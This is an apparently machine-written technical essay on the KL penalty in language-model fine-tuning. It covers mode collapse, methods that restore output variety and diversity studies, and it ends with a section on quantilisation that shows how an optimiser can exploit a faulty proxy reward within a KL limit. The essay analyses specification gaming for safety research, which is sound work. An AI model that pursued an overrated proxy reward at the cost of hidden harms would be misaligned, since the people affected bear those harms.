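The KL-penalised objective is different because the penalty on a reply grows as the model gives that reply more often. At the target distribution for β = 1, each of the three replies has the same reward after its penalty:

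r(y) − ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = 0.559

Shifting a little probability from one reply to another therefore gains nothing, and the penalty alone keeps the model's probability spread across different replies.

Nobody in the exchange disputed this mathematics. Korbak, Perez and Buckley presented the collapse as the flaw in reward maximisation, while Christiano saw it as what reward maximisation should do.

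Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides had different kinds of writing in mind. The Bayesian derivation treats a model as a distribution over whole texts, with no prompt. A model that writes the same sentence whenever it is free to write anything is useless, but an assistant with one best reply for each prompt is much less strange. Its conversations would still vary with what people asked and what had already been said.

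The task matters too. A commenter who questioned the premise contrasted weather with mazes. Weather is too chaotic for a limited model to predict exactly, so a forecaster should spread probability over the possible outcomes. But for someone who wants the shortest path through a maze, the exact path is better than a spread over several short ones.

Even in the weather example, a forecaster can express uncertainty without random output, by saying "70% chance of rain" every time the same data come in. A developer can reward such replies with a scoring rule under which forecasters score best on average by stating their real beliefs.

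### One correct answer and several tries

A guessing game makes the two positions easier to compare. In the game, a question has one correct answer, and a model gives four candidates probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being correct. These probabilities are well calibrated, so answers given a probability of 0.4 are correct 40% of the time.

With one try, always guessing the likeliest answer wins with probability 0.40. Sampling a guess from the beliefs wins less often, because the model often picks an answer it considers unlikely:

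0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Now give the model two tries and count a win if either guess is right. Repeating the likeliest answer still wins 0.40, since the second guess adds nothing. Sampling twice wins 0.50. Guessing the two likeliest answers, one after the other, wins 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. More tries widen the gap between repetition and the other strategies:

| Number of tries | Repeat the likeliest answer | Sample from the beliefs each time | Work down the list |
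|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Christiano can cite the last column in support. Working down the list involves no randomness, and no other strategy does better in any row. He had anticipated this case in his comment, where he described the correct reward as solving the problem given that none of the previous tries worked. Under that reward, an answer that has already failed is worth nothing and the second most likely answer becomes the best one, so optimising the reward produces varied answers.

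Korbak can point to the second column, which shows the strategy a developer will get by rewarding single answers and training until the model has fully collapsed. From the second try on, it is the worst of the three. A model that kept its spread would have done better, even though nobody had thought to reward variety. Since developers do not always know in advance how people will use a model, this is a reason to keep variety as insurance against an incomplete reward, but it does not apply if the reward already covers the way people use the model.

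The table also gives no direct support to staying close to web text, because its third column uses the model's estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct, whereas a pretrained model's probabilities estimate what people would write. If a popular mistake reverses the order of the probabilities, the pretrained model writes the four answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Sampling from it then succeeds with probability 0.20 in one try and 0.35 in two, which is worse than repeating the answer most likely to be correct. Variety helps here only if the model gives enough probability to answers that might be right.

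### When randomness is worth having

In several real situations a random policy beats every deterministic one. In each of them, at least one assumption of the linearity argument fails.

The first assumption is that the model produces a single output or can coordinate its outputs. Suppose two copies of a model receive the same prompt and cannot see each other's answers. They cannot work down the list, because neither knows whether it is first or second. If both follow the same deterministic policy, they give the same answer and win at most 0.40. Randomness helps in this case, as Christiano acknowledged when he wrote that it can be useful for a model without memory.

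The expected reward is no longer linear here, because if each copy gives a certain answer with probability q, at least one of the two copies gives it with probability 1 − (1 − q)². The best policy gives the four answers with probabilities of about 0.54, 0.38, 0.08 and 0. It wins with probability 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 from sampling answers according to the beliefs. The policy's probabilities depend on the beliefs and the number of copies, not on how often people write each answer. A developer could also number the copies and tell the second one to give its second most likely answer, which brings the chance of winning back to 0.70 without any randomness.

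Opponents who adapt are another exception. For example, suppose an auditor can check only one of two invoices, worth 300 and 100. A fraudster can fake either invoice, and gains its value if the auditor checks the other one. The fraudster knows the auditor's habits but not which invoice the auditor will check that day.

| Auditor's policy | The fraudster's best choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
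| Always check the larger invoice | The smaller | 100 |
| Always check the smaller invoice | The larger | 300 |
| Check each half the time | The larger | 150 |
| Check the larger 75% of the time | Either | 75 |

The best policy is random because the reward for checking an invoice depends on how often the auditor checks it. If the fraudster's choice were fixed, the auditor would again have a deterministic best reply. A language model faces a similar situation when it selects items for inspection, bluffs in a game or deals with people who repeatedly probe it for a weak spot. But a policy can be too random. Checking each invoice half the time, for example, loses more than always checking the larger one. A model of how auditors usually write about their work would give the right frequency only by luck.

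Exploration is the exception that matters most during training. The linearity argument assumes that the rewards are already known, but a reinforcement learning algorithm has to discover them by trying replies. Such algorithms typically raise the probability of replies that scored better than the model's average. If a model has collapsed onto reply B, every sample gets a reward of 1 and the average is 1, so no reply beats the average. The model never tries C or learns that its reward is 2. Christiano and Kirk both had this in mind when they defended the penalty as an aid to training.

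The need for exploration can justify randomness only while a model is still learning, so it doesn't explain why a finished model's output distribution should stay spread out. Korbak repeated to Hilton that better exploration cannot fix collapse, because the optimal policy is itself the problem. Someone who shares Christiano's view would agree about exploration but deny that the optimal policy is a problem.

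Finally, some goals apply to a model's outputs as a whole, not to each text. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, wanted half of a model's biographies to be about women. No fixed score for individual biographies can make the even split the only optimum, because the model can do just as well by always producing one top-scoring biography. So to put diversity into the reward, as Christiano proposed, the developer has to reward sets of outputs or add a term to the objective that depends on the distribution of outputs.

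The KL penalty is already a term of this second kind, so it meets Kirk's demand that diversity should appear in the objective. But it may not be the right term, because, as the rearrangement into two parts showed, it rewards both entropy and text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Someone who cares only about variety has no use for the second part, so an argument for variety does not by itself justify staying close to human writing. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, later proposed an objective with a separate entropy term.

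### Four ways in which closeness could matter

Korbak's contrast between instrumental and inherent value leaves out some possibilities. It helps to separate four.

Closeness could have final value, or inherent value in the strict sense, which means that people want it for its own sake. Someone who holds this view would accept somewhat worse replies from a model to keep it closer to human writing, even if the closeness brought no other benefit.

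Closeness could also be part of the task itself. If a novelist asks a model how teenagers in a certain town would describe their school, a good answer has to resemble what those teenagers would say. A model that gave only the wisest or best-written description would fail, because succeeding at prediction means matching the data.

The pretrained distribution may also be evidence of what people want. People tend to write things that they or their readers find true, useful or interesting, so how common a reply is provides some evidence of its worth. This evidence may be weak, but it can still correct a noisy reward.

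Lastly, closeness could be only a means to another end, such as keeping text readable, helping a model explore or slowing training down. A developer then has reason to keep it only if it does that job better, or with less effort, than the alternatives.

These four possibilities have different consequences for β as the reward improves. The case of evidence is the easiest to work out. Suppose a developer has two independent estimates of how good a reply is, one from human writing and one from a reward model. The best weighted average gives the first estimate a weight of

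(error variance of the reward model) / (sum of both error variances)

If the reward model and human writing are equally noisy, human writing gets half the weight. Its weight falls to about 1% if the reward model's error variance is a hundredth of that of human writing, and to zero if the reward is perfect. Someone who defends closeness because human writing is useful evidence therefore agrees with Christiano about the ideal case, and disagrees only about how near developers are to it.

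Even a model tuned for prediction should stay close to the pretrained model only to the extent that the pretrained model predicts well. A predictor has to match its data, which the pretrained model only approximates. If a developer can reliably score predictions against what people actually wrote, that score already favours a model that matches the data, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model adds nothing. Where the pretrained model predicts badly, the penalty does harm by holding the tuned model near the pretrained model's mistakes.

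Final value is the only one of the four that keeps β above zero when the reward for outputs is perfect, so it is worth asking what kind of value it would be. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that philosophers had conflated two distinctions. The first, between final and instrumental goods, concerns whether people value a thing as an end or as a means. The second, between intrinsic and extrinsic goods, concerns whether a thing has its goodness in itself or gets it from another source.

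A good can be final without being intrinsic. As Korsgaard reads Kant, happiness is a final good because people pursue it for its own sake, but an extrinsic one because it is good only if the happy person has a good will. She makes a similar point about finely enamelled frying pans, which people may choose partly for their own sake, though they would hardly do so if nobody cooked.

Closeness to the pretrained distribution is very unlikely to be an intrinsic good. If it were, it would be just as good for a model trained only on spam to stay close to spam. Korbak speaks of the knowledge, reasoning and values that web text contains, which suggests that closeness is good because those contents are good. But closeness could still be a final good, valued as an end and not only as a means, even if its value depends on what the text contains. A person might want AI systems to carry on human ways of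 thinking and writing as an end in itself, while accepting that this would lose its point if human writing were worthless.

### What each position needs

The four senses make it possible to say what each participant has to defend.

| Position | Sense of value it needs | β under a perfect reward for outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: closeness is a hack | Mere means | Goes to zero |
| Kirk: the penalty is an optimisation hack | Mere means, unless people turn out to want the posterior itself | Goes to zero, with the same exception |
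| Korbak: web text is already roughly aligned | Evidence | Goes to zero |
| Korbak: closeness has inherent value for an oracle | Final value, or part of the task | Stays above zero only for final value |
| Korbak, Perez and Buckley: nobody wants only the best text | Final value of a varied distribution, or part of the task | Stays above zero only for final value |

The oracle, Korbak's main example of inherent value, does not fit well. People consult an oracle to get correct answers. If a developer can tell which answers are correct, the oracle is in effect a decision-maker whose only action is to reply, so the linearity argument applies and the best oracle gives the best answer every time.

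The penalty can also work against such an oracle. Suppose a reference model answers a question with a popular misconception with probability 0.9 and with the truth with probability 0.001, which makes the misconception 900 times as likely. For the tuned model to give the two answers equally often, the reward for the truth must exceed the reward for the misconception by β · ln 900, or about 6.8β. This difference is needed even if the model has already learned the truth, and it reflects how seldom people write the truth down.

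Korbak could reply that an oracle needs the knowledge and habits of reasoning it gained in pretraining, and that heavy tuning may destroy them. This concern is reasonable, but it is about what a model can do, while the penalty depends on how often the model gives each output. A model can keep everything it learned about chemistry and still answer each chemistry question the same way every time. If the reason to stay close to the pretrained distribution is to preserve knowledge, closeness is only a means to that end.

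Korbak's argument would have been stronger if its example had been a simulator instead of an oracle. Someone who wants to know how voters might react to a speech needs a range of reactions in realistic proportions, and a collapsed model would give only one. This user does want a model of a distribution over texts. But matching a distribution is then part of the task, and the one to match is the distribution of voters' reactions. Here too, the pretrained model is a starting point whose accuracy the developer can check and improve.

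Christiano advises people to capture what they care about and then optimise it, but he leaves open what that is. If some people care about closeness for its own sake, then on his advice they should include it in the objective, for example through a KL penalty with a fixed β. He could then object that the penalty measures closeness badly or that he does not share the preference, but not that the penalty is a hack. So if anyone, on reflection, wants closeness for its own sake, his argument does not defeat the claim that it has final value.

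Kirk was therefore right to treat part of the question as empirical. A fair test would ask people to choose between two models whose replies they rate equally good on every question, one of them much closer to human writing. It would also have to rule out other benefits, such as more variety over repeated use or a lower risk of hidden errors, because people who prefer the closer model for those reasons value closeness as a means to something else. Nobody in the exchange offered such evidence. Korbak only suggested that closeness might have inherent value, and his reasons mostly support valuing it as evidence or as protection against a reward model that can't be fully trusted.

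## Variety of outputs: inherited from the pretrained model or rewarded directly

A pretrained model can continue a story or a proof in many ways, and developers have relied on the KL penalty to preserve some of that variety in the tuned model. Christiano doubted that staying close to the pretrained model was a good way to get variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give this doubt a mathematical basis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They find that, under common settings, a model that perfectly optimised the penalised objective would still put nearly all its probability on one kind of output.

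### Why the penalised objective can have a collapsed solution

Their argument compares two outputs at a time. In the target distribution, the normalising constant cancels out of the ratio between them:

ln( π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If the reference model assigns two outputs the same probability, the odds between them after tuning depend only on the gap in their rewards divided by β. A small β therefore turns small reward gaps into large differences in probability. With Anthropic's setting of 0.001, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, and a gap of 0.005 makes it about 148 times as probable.

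When the reward comes from a check, however, every correct answer gets the same reward, so tuning preserves the reference model's ratio between correct answers' probabilities, as in the "Paris" case. Suppose the reference model gives one of two correct answers a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.003. The ratio stays 100 to 1 at every β. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero and that of the more common correct answer rises to 99%.

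GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, since they call a distribution multimodal only if all its high-reward outputs have high probability. But the pretrained model already had this imbalance, and tuning removed only wrong answers. The formula therefore describes two different problems. Tuning destroys existing variety when rewards are unequal and β is small, while the target inherits any lack of variety in the pretrained model when rewards are equal.

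When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which output the tuned model favours. In an example from the paper, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a less familiar one has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95.

| β | Target odds, familiar answer to higher-reward answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 |
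| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 11 billion |

Only one value of β makes the two answers equally likely, and a third answer would usually need a different value. A developer therefore cannot get the model to produce a whole range of good answers by adjusting β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves what looks like the opposite result, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every output keeps a probability above zero. Both results are correct, because an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible but will never appear in practice.

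Another possible remedy is to swap the arguments of the penalty and use KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows without limit when the tuned model drops something the reference model used to write. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equally rewarded answers still keep their old ratio. Unequal rewards have a milder effect than before, but the variety this saves is not necessarily worth having. For the three replies A, B and C from the earlier sections, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β at 0.1, the formula gives C 0.940, B 0.025 and A 0.035. The worst reply is more common than the middling one, simply because the reference model liked it so much.

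### A bonus for good outputs that the reference model rarely produces

The fix that GX-Chen and colleagues propose leaves the penalty alone and changes the reward. A developer sets a threshold for what counts as good. In each batch of samples, the algorithm picks as its anchor, z, the good output that the reference model finds most probable. Every good output y then gets a new reward:

r(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

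Outputs below the threshold keep their old reward. With β at 0.1, the two correct answers from before work out as follows.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.697 |
| Original reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| New reward | 1 | 1.46 | 0 |
| New target | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |

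They tested the method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), on three tasks. In the simplest, a language model with 3 billion parameters had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and it received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs without MARA converged on just one of the numbers. Many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

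The results on creative questions are less clear. The team tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real chat requests using a reward model. They then tested it on separate questions, scoring its answers with a different reward model and counting how many meaningfully different answers it gave to each question. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and RLOO are ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. The last two rows use the same penalty with its arguments in opposite orders.

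| Model | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, swapped penalty | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

Ordinary tuning barely reduced the number of distinct answers here, so there was little collapse to correct. With the usual penalty, MARA's lead in distinct answers was about the size of the statistical error. The version with the swapped penalty did better on both counts. By one measure, however, the untuned model's answers differed more in meaning than those of any tuned model.

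The third task was drug discovery, where a model writes molecules as strings of characters and a simulation scores them. Over five runs per setting, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a leading method, and needed fewer evaluations to find them. The number of structurally different groups among the molecules hardly changed.

These results partly support each side of the 2022 dispute. GX-Chen and colleagues agree with Korbak that penalised tuning "is inherently a distribution matching problem", and they derive their method from the target distribution. But the variety comes from changing the reward, as Christiano and Kirk recommended. Among good outputs, MARA doesn't reward closeness to the reference model at all, because its new reward contains −β · ln π_ref(y). This term exactly cancels the penalty's preference for text that is probable under the reference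 model and leaves only the penalty's reward for entropy.

This causes problems when the reward leaves something out. With the "Paris" reward, MARA's target gives every text that mentions Paris the same probability instead of keeping GPT-2's original proportions, and most strings of tokens that contain the word are gibberish. In practice, training starts from a fluent model and may never get near that target. Still, the method depends on the reward to place only good texts above the threshold, and it removes the closeness to the pretrained model that kept the prose readable.

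### Collapse on the way to the target

In the task with two numbers, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the model preferred before tuning, but some settled on 2. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the reference model's preference for 1 at every β, and a run that produced only 2s cannot have reached its target. GX-Chen and colleagues write in the 2026 version of their abstract that the objective causes collapse regardless of the algorithm. That may be true, but the runs that settled on 2 suggest that training can also cause collapse by itself.

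*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. An algorithm that samples from the model sees common outputs more often than rare ones and so reinforces them more often, even if both are equally good. The proposed correction divides each reward by the model's current probability for that outcome. If each update treats this divisor as a constant, training increases

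Σ r(o) · ln p(o)

which is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.5 end up at two thirds and one third. The KL penalty is then no longer needed against collapse and only sets how far the model stays near the reference. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the correction reduced collapse on reasoning and molecule tasks while matching or exceeding the usual performance.

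A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had earlier proposed a different change to the training rule. Under the usual rule, a model that has already learned that "wedding" earns more than "party" keeps raising the probability of "wedding" indefinitely. Under the modified rule, each reward moves the model by a fixed amount and the updates then stop. In the simplest setting, each output's final probability is proportional to its initial probability times e^reward. This is the target distribution at β = 1, reached without any penalty. When co-author Michael Einhorn tried the rule on a tiny network playing the prisoner's dilemma, the network kept a mixed strategy, but its behaviour varied from run to run and may have been drifting toward pure chance.

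A commenter on the post objected that a model choosing between ice cream and a slap in the face should not sometimes choose the slap. This objection applies to every method in this family. Making an answer's probability proportional to its reward has the same defect, since a mediocre answer with half the top reward appears half as often as the best one. MARA avoids this by encouraging variety only among answers whose reward is above a threshold.

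### Training toward a filtered distribution

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) treat the untuned model, conditioned on answering correctly, as the ideal target. This is the same target that GX-Chen and colleagues criticise. They argue that variety is lost because reinforcement learning approaches this target by minimising KL(model ‖ target), which hardly penalises the model for ignoring some correct answers.

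Minimising KL(target ‖ model) charges heavily for that omission, but it tolerates some wrong answers. The team therefore used a family of divergences with a setting α, where 0 corresponds to KL(target ‖ model) and 1 to KL(model ‖ target). During training, a wrong answer scores −1 and a correct one scores

( target probability / model probability )^(1−α) − 1

with a cap at 10. Consider a correct proof to which the model gives a hundredth of its target probability. At α = 0.25 it scores 30.6, which the cap cuts to 10. At α = 0.999 it scores 0.005, practically the same as a proof that the model already gives often enough. A low α thus pushes the model to recover neglected answers, while a high α reproduces ordinary reinforcement learning.

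The experiments used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The team tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each.

| Method | Attempts that succeed | Theorems proved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Filtered target, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
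| Filtered target, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Filtered target, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Ordinary GRPO made single attempts much more reliable, but the trained model could no longer prove 11 theorems that the original model could. On one theorem, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. The model trained with the filtered target at α = 0.25 proved four more theorems than the original model. It proved three more than the model trained using GRPO with a strong penalty, which is a small margin on a test of 200.

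The penalty did preserve variety here, but probably not because of its target distribution. At β = 0.1, that distribution multiplies the original model's odds of a correct proof by e^10, or about 22,000. If the original model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts, a model that reached the target would prove it in more than 99%. The tuned model averaged 60.7%, so it must have stopped far short of the target, and some of its variety came from not having moved far from the original model.

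The comparison also does not settle whether the loss of variety comes from the target or the divergence. The GRPO run that lost theorems had no penalty, so any mixture of correct proofs was optimal and there was no single target. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters mainly when a network is too limited to represent its target. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the effect in their runs comes from such limits or from the course of training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss of variety to KL(model ‖ target), and proposes a method that approximates KL(target ‖ model) over groups of sampled answers.

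A model that keeps more variety this way passes the check less often. At α = 0.25, 38% of attempts still failed. This does little harm for proofs, because Lean rejects the failures. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that it could be more worrying when developers use such methods to make a model follow a behaviour policy, where there may be nothing to catch the exceptions.

### How much variety tuning removes

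Kirk and colleagues had already found that tuning on human feedback reduced variety. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) looked at tasks where a lack of variety directly hurts performance. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with Meta's own tuned version and three from the Tülu recipe, which applies supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO, which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model), and finally reinforcement learning.

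They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, but the tuned models' answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread. Meta's tuned model answered "7" most of the time; the base models also favoured 7, but much less. When asked for ten numbers in a row, some tuned models spread their choices more evenly than the base model by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random.

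Each model then played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors, and a game in which it hid in one of several places. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always chose the best immediate reply. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
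| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, supervised and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did better than all the tuned ones, which supports the idea that pretraining supplies useful variety, but it did worse than dice. A developer who needed unpredictable play would do better to reward unpredictability directly, or give the model a random number generator, than to keep the model close to the base model.

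In the hide-and-seek column, variety fell by 45 points during supervised fine-tuning, another 36 during DPO and only 3 during reinforcement learning. The reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already, so a KL penalty cannot preserve the variety lost at that stage.

Other studies disagree about which stage is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.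 If the reference model has already learned such a habit, keeping the tuned model close to it preserves the habit.

West and Potts ran 12 small poetry contests, in which people made a total of 720 comparisons between pairs of poems, judging one quality at a time. Each contest had 15 four-line poems, five from the base model and five from each of two tuned models. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most pleasant on none, and the overall favourite on one. People's preferences had a weak positive correlation with pleasantness (0.34) and almost none with originality (−0.08). Such preferences would provide little signal for training a reward model to favour original poems.

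Some measures of lost variety are misleading because they ignore how much variety is appropriate for each question. Liu found that after tuning, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a model's answers all had the same meaning. Many of those questions have one true answer, so a model that always gives it has not lost any useful variety.

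Comparisons between models face a similar problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests, and reported that models repeat themselves and resemble one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of its central results. Several methods of analysis contradicted the best-known example, that models' metaphors about time fall into just two clusters. They also objected that the original work compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. Some similarity remained even so, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

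The pretrained model is not a neutral standard of variety either. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that some diversity is lost when developers collect the data, which reflect the world unevenly, and more is lost when models fail to capture all the diversity in the data. Staying close to the pretrained model can at best preserve the diversity that remains.

### Raters' taste for typical text

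The poetry contests suggest that the reward itself may cause collapse. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that human raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that estimated these preferences perfectly would learn the same bias, and collecting more ratings would not remove it.

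The target distribution shows how such a bias compounds. Suppose the raters' reward equals the true quality of a response plus a small bonus, c · ln π_ref(y), for being typical. The target is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) · e^(quality/β)

If c and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and two equally good answers with odds of 100 to 1 before tuning have odds of 10,000 to 1 afterwards. If β is 0.01 instead, the exponent is 11 and the odds reach 10²² to 1. The penalty alone would preserve the pretrained odds, which already favour typical text, and the raters' preference for typical text increases them. Closeness and the reward therefore err in the same direction, so neither corrects the other.

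The same researchers proposed a workaround, verbalized sampling, that needs no training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random from the list. Asking for one joke five times may produce the same joke each time, but asking for five jokes at once makes variety part of the task, so a model can satisfy the request even if it always produces the same list.

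Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity of responses, contrary to the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that only changes in training would help. To the extent that prompting works, a collapsed model can still produce the alternatives but doesn't when prompted for one answer. That weakens the case for permanently accepting lower reward to keep its single answers varied.

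### Matching the spread of human opinion

Questions of opinion are different because the right amount of variety depends on how many people hold each view. For example, 60% of a population might hold view A, 30% view B and 10% view C.

Whether a model should reproduce the spread depends on what the user wants. If someone asks for guidance on a contested question, random sampling serves them badly, because one user in ten would see only C and might never learn that most people disagree. A reply that sets out all three views and their shares gives every user the same information without any randomness. Sampling is necessary when each output stands for one person, as in the earlier example of voters' reactions to a speech, or when a researcher uses a model to test a survey before paying human respondents.

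Tuned models have done poorly at reproducing the spread of answers in a population. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which simulated populations varied less than real ones and differences between groups shrank. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that the estimates also leaned toward the views of particular demographic groups. Researchers usually blamed gaps in the training data or biases acquired in tuning. The 2026 paper points to a more direct cause. When a tuned model answers as one respondent, its next-token probabilities are so concentrated that repeated calls cannot reproduce the spread, even if the model can describe it.

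A researcher could therefore ask the model what share of people hold each view, then draw the simulated respondents with an ordinary random number generator. This fixes the sampling, but if the model wrongly estimates that 80% of people hold view A, the simulated survey will still be wrong.

Staying close to the pretrained model doesn't guarantee the right shares either. Suppose that model gives the three views shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Penalised tuning replaces these with the survey's 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 if the rewards are β · ln(0.60/0.80), β · ln(0.30/0.15) and β · ln(0.10/0.05), or −0.29β, 0.69β and 0.69β. Fine-tuning on real answers is simpler, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can bring a model's diversity closer to the desired level, whether the model starts with too little or too much.

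Both routes need data on a population, and somebody has to choose that population. A model for a town council might have to match the town's residents rather than the people who write most of the web. Developers may also want proportions that no existing population has, as Khalifa and colleagues did with their biographies.

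## How far closeness protects against a wrong reward

Developers most often defend the KL penalty as protection against a faulty reward. A reward model overrates some outputs, and a tuned model that stays close to its reference should rarely produce them. This argument works only if the reference model behaves acceptably and if limiting divergence also limits how often bad outputs appear, but neither condition holds as generally as it seems to.

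### Sampling from the best part of a trusted distribution

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a simpler guarantee than the KL penalty. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser picks a random action from the top few per cent of a trusted distribution, ranked by expected reward. The trusted distribution might describe how likely a person would be to take each action. In the three-reply example, C has the highest reward and B the next highest. A quantiliser that keeps the best tenth takes all 0.05 of C's probability and another 0.05 from B, so it picks each of them half the time.

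Write γ(a) for the trusted probability of an action and q for the fraction the quantiliser keeps. It divides the probability of each action it keeps by q and drops the rest. An action on the boundary gets something in between. So, for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), never negative, that the reward leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

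Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most the trusted distribution's expected harm divided by q. If a person would cause a particular disaster once in a million actions and q is 0.01, the quantiliser causes it at most once in 10,000 actions. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%.

A limit on KL divergence guarantees much less. Keeping the top 1% puts a quantiliser ln 100, or 4.6 nats, away from the trusted distribution. Another policy at the same divergence could cause the disaster 38% of the time:

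0.38 · ln(0.38 / 0.000001) + 0.62 · ln(0.62 / 0.999999) ≈ 4.6

A quantiliser limits the ratio of each action's probability to its probability under the base distribution. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio across actions, so a policy can stay within a KL limit while making one action much more likely. An optimiser would do this with a disastrous action if its proxy reward were far higher than that of any other action.

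Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the quantiliser's bound weakens when the reward underrates some actions as well as overrating others. In the trusted distribution, actions that are better than their reward indicates may offset those that are worse, but the quantiliser may keep only the worse ones. If the reward can underrate an action by up to c, the guarantee worsens by up to c · (1/q − 1), which is 99c at q = 0.01. If it can underrate actions without limit, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

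Actions from the trusted distribution must also cause little harm on average, and someone has to know that they do. A commenter on the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. The proof needs only a finite average, not an upper limit, but the objection matters in practice because a million harmless actions are weak evidence against a disaster that happens once in ten million actions.

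Finally, the bound applies only to a single choice. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that makes six choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions a million times more likely. Applying q to whole plans would restore the bound, but the quantiliser would then have to rank whole plans. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

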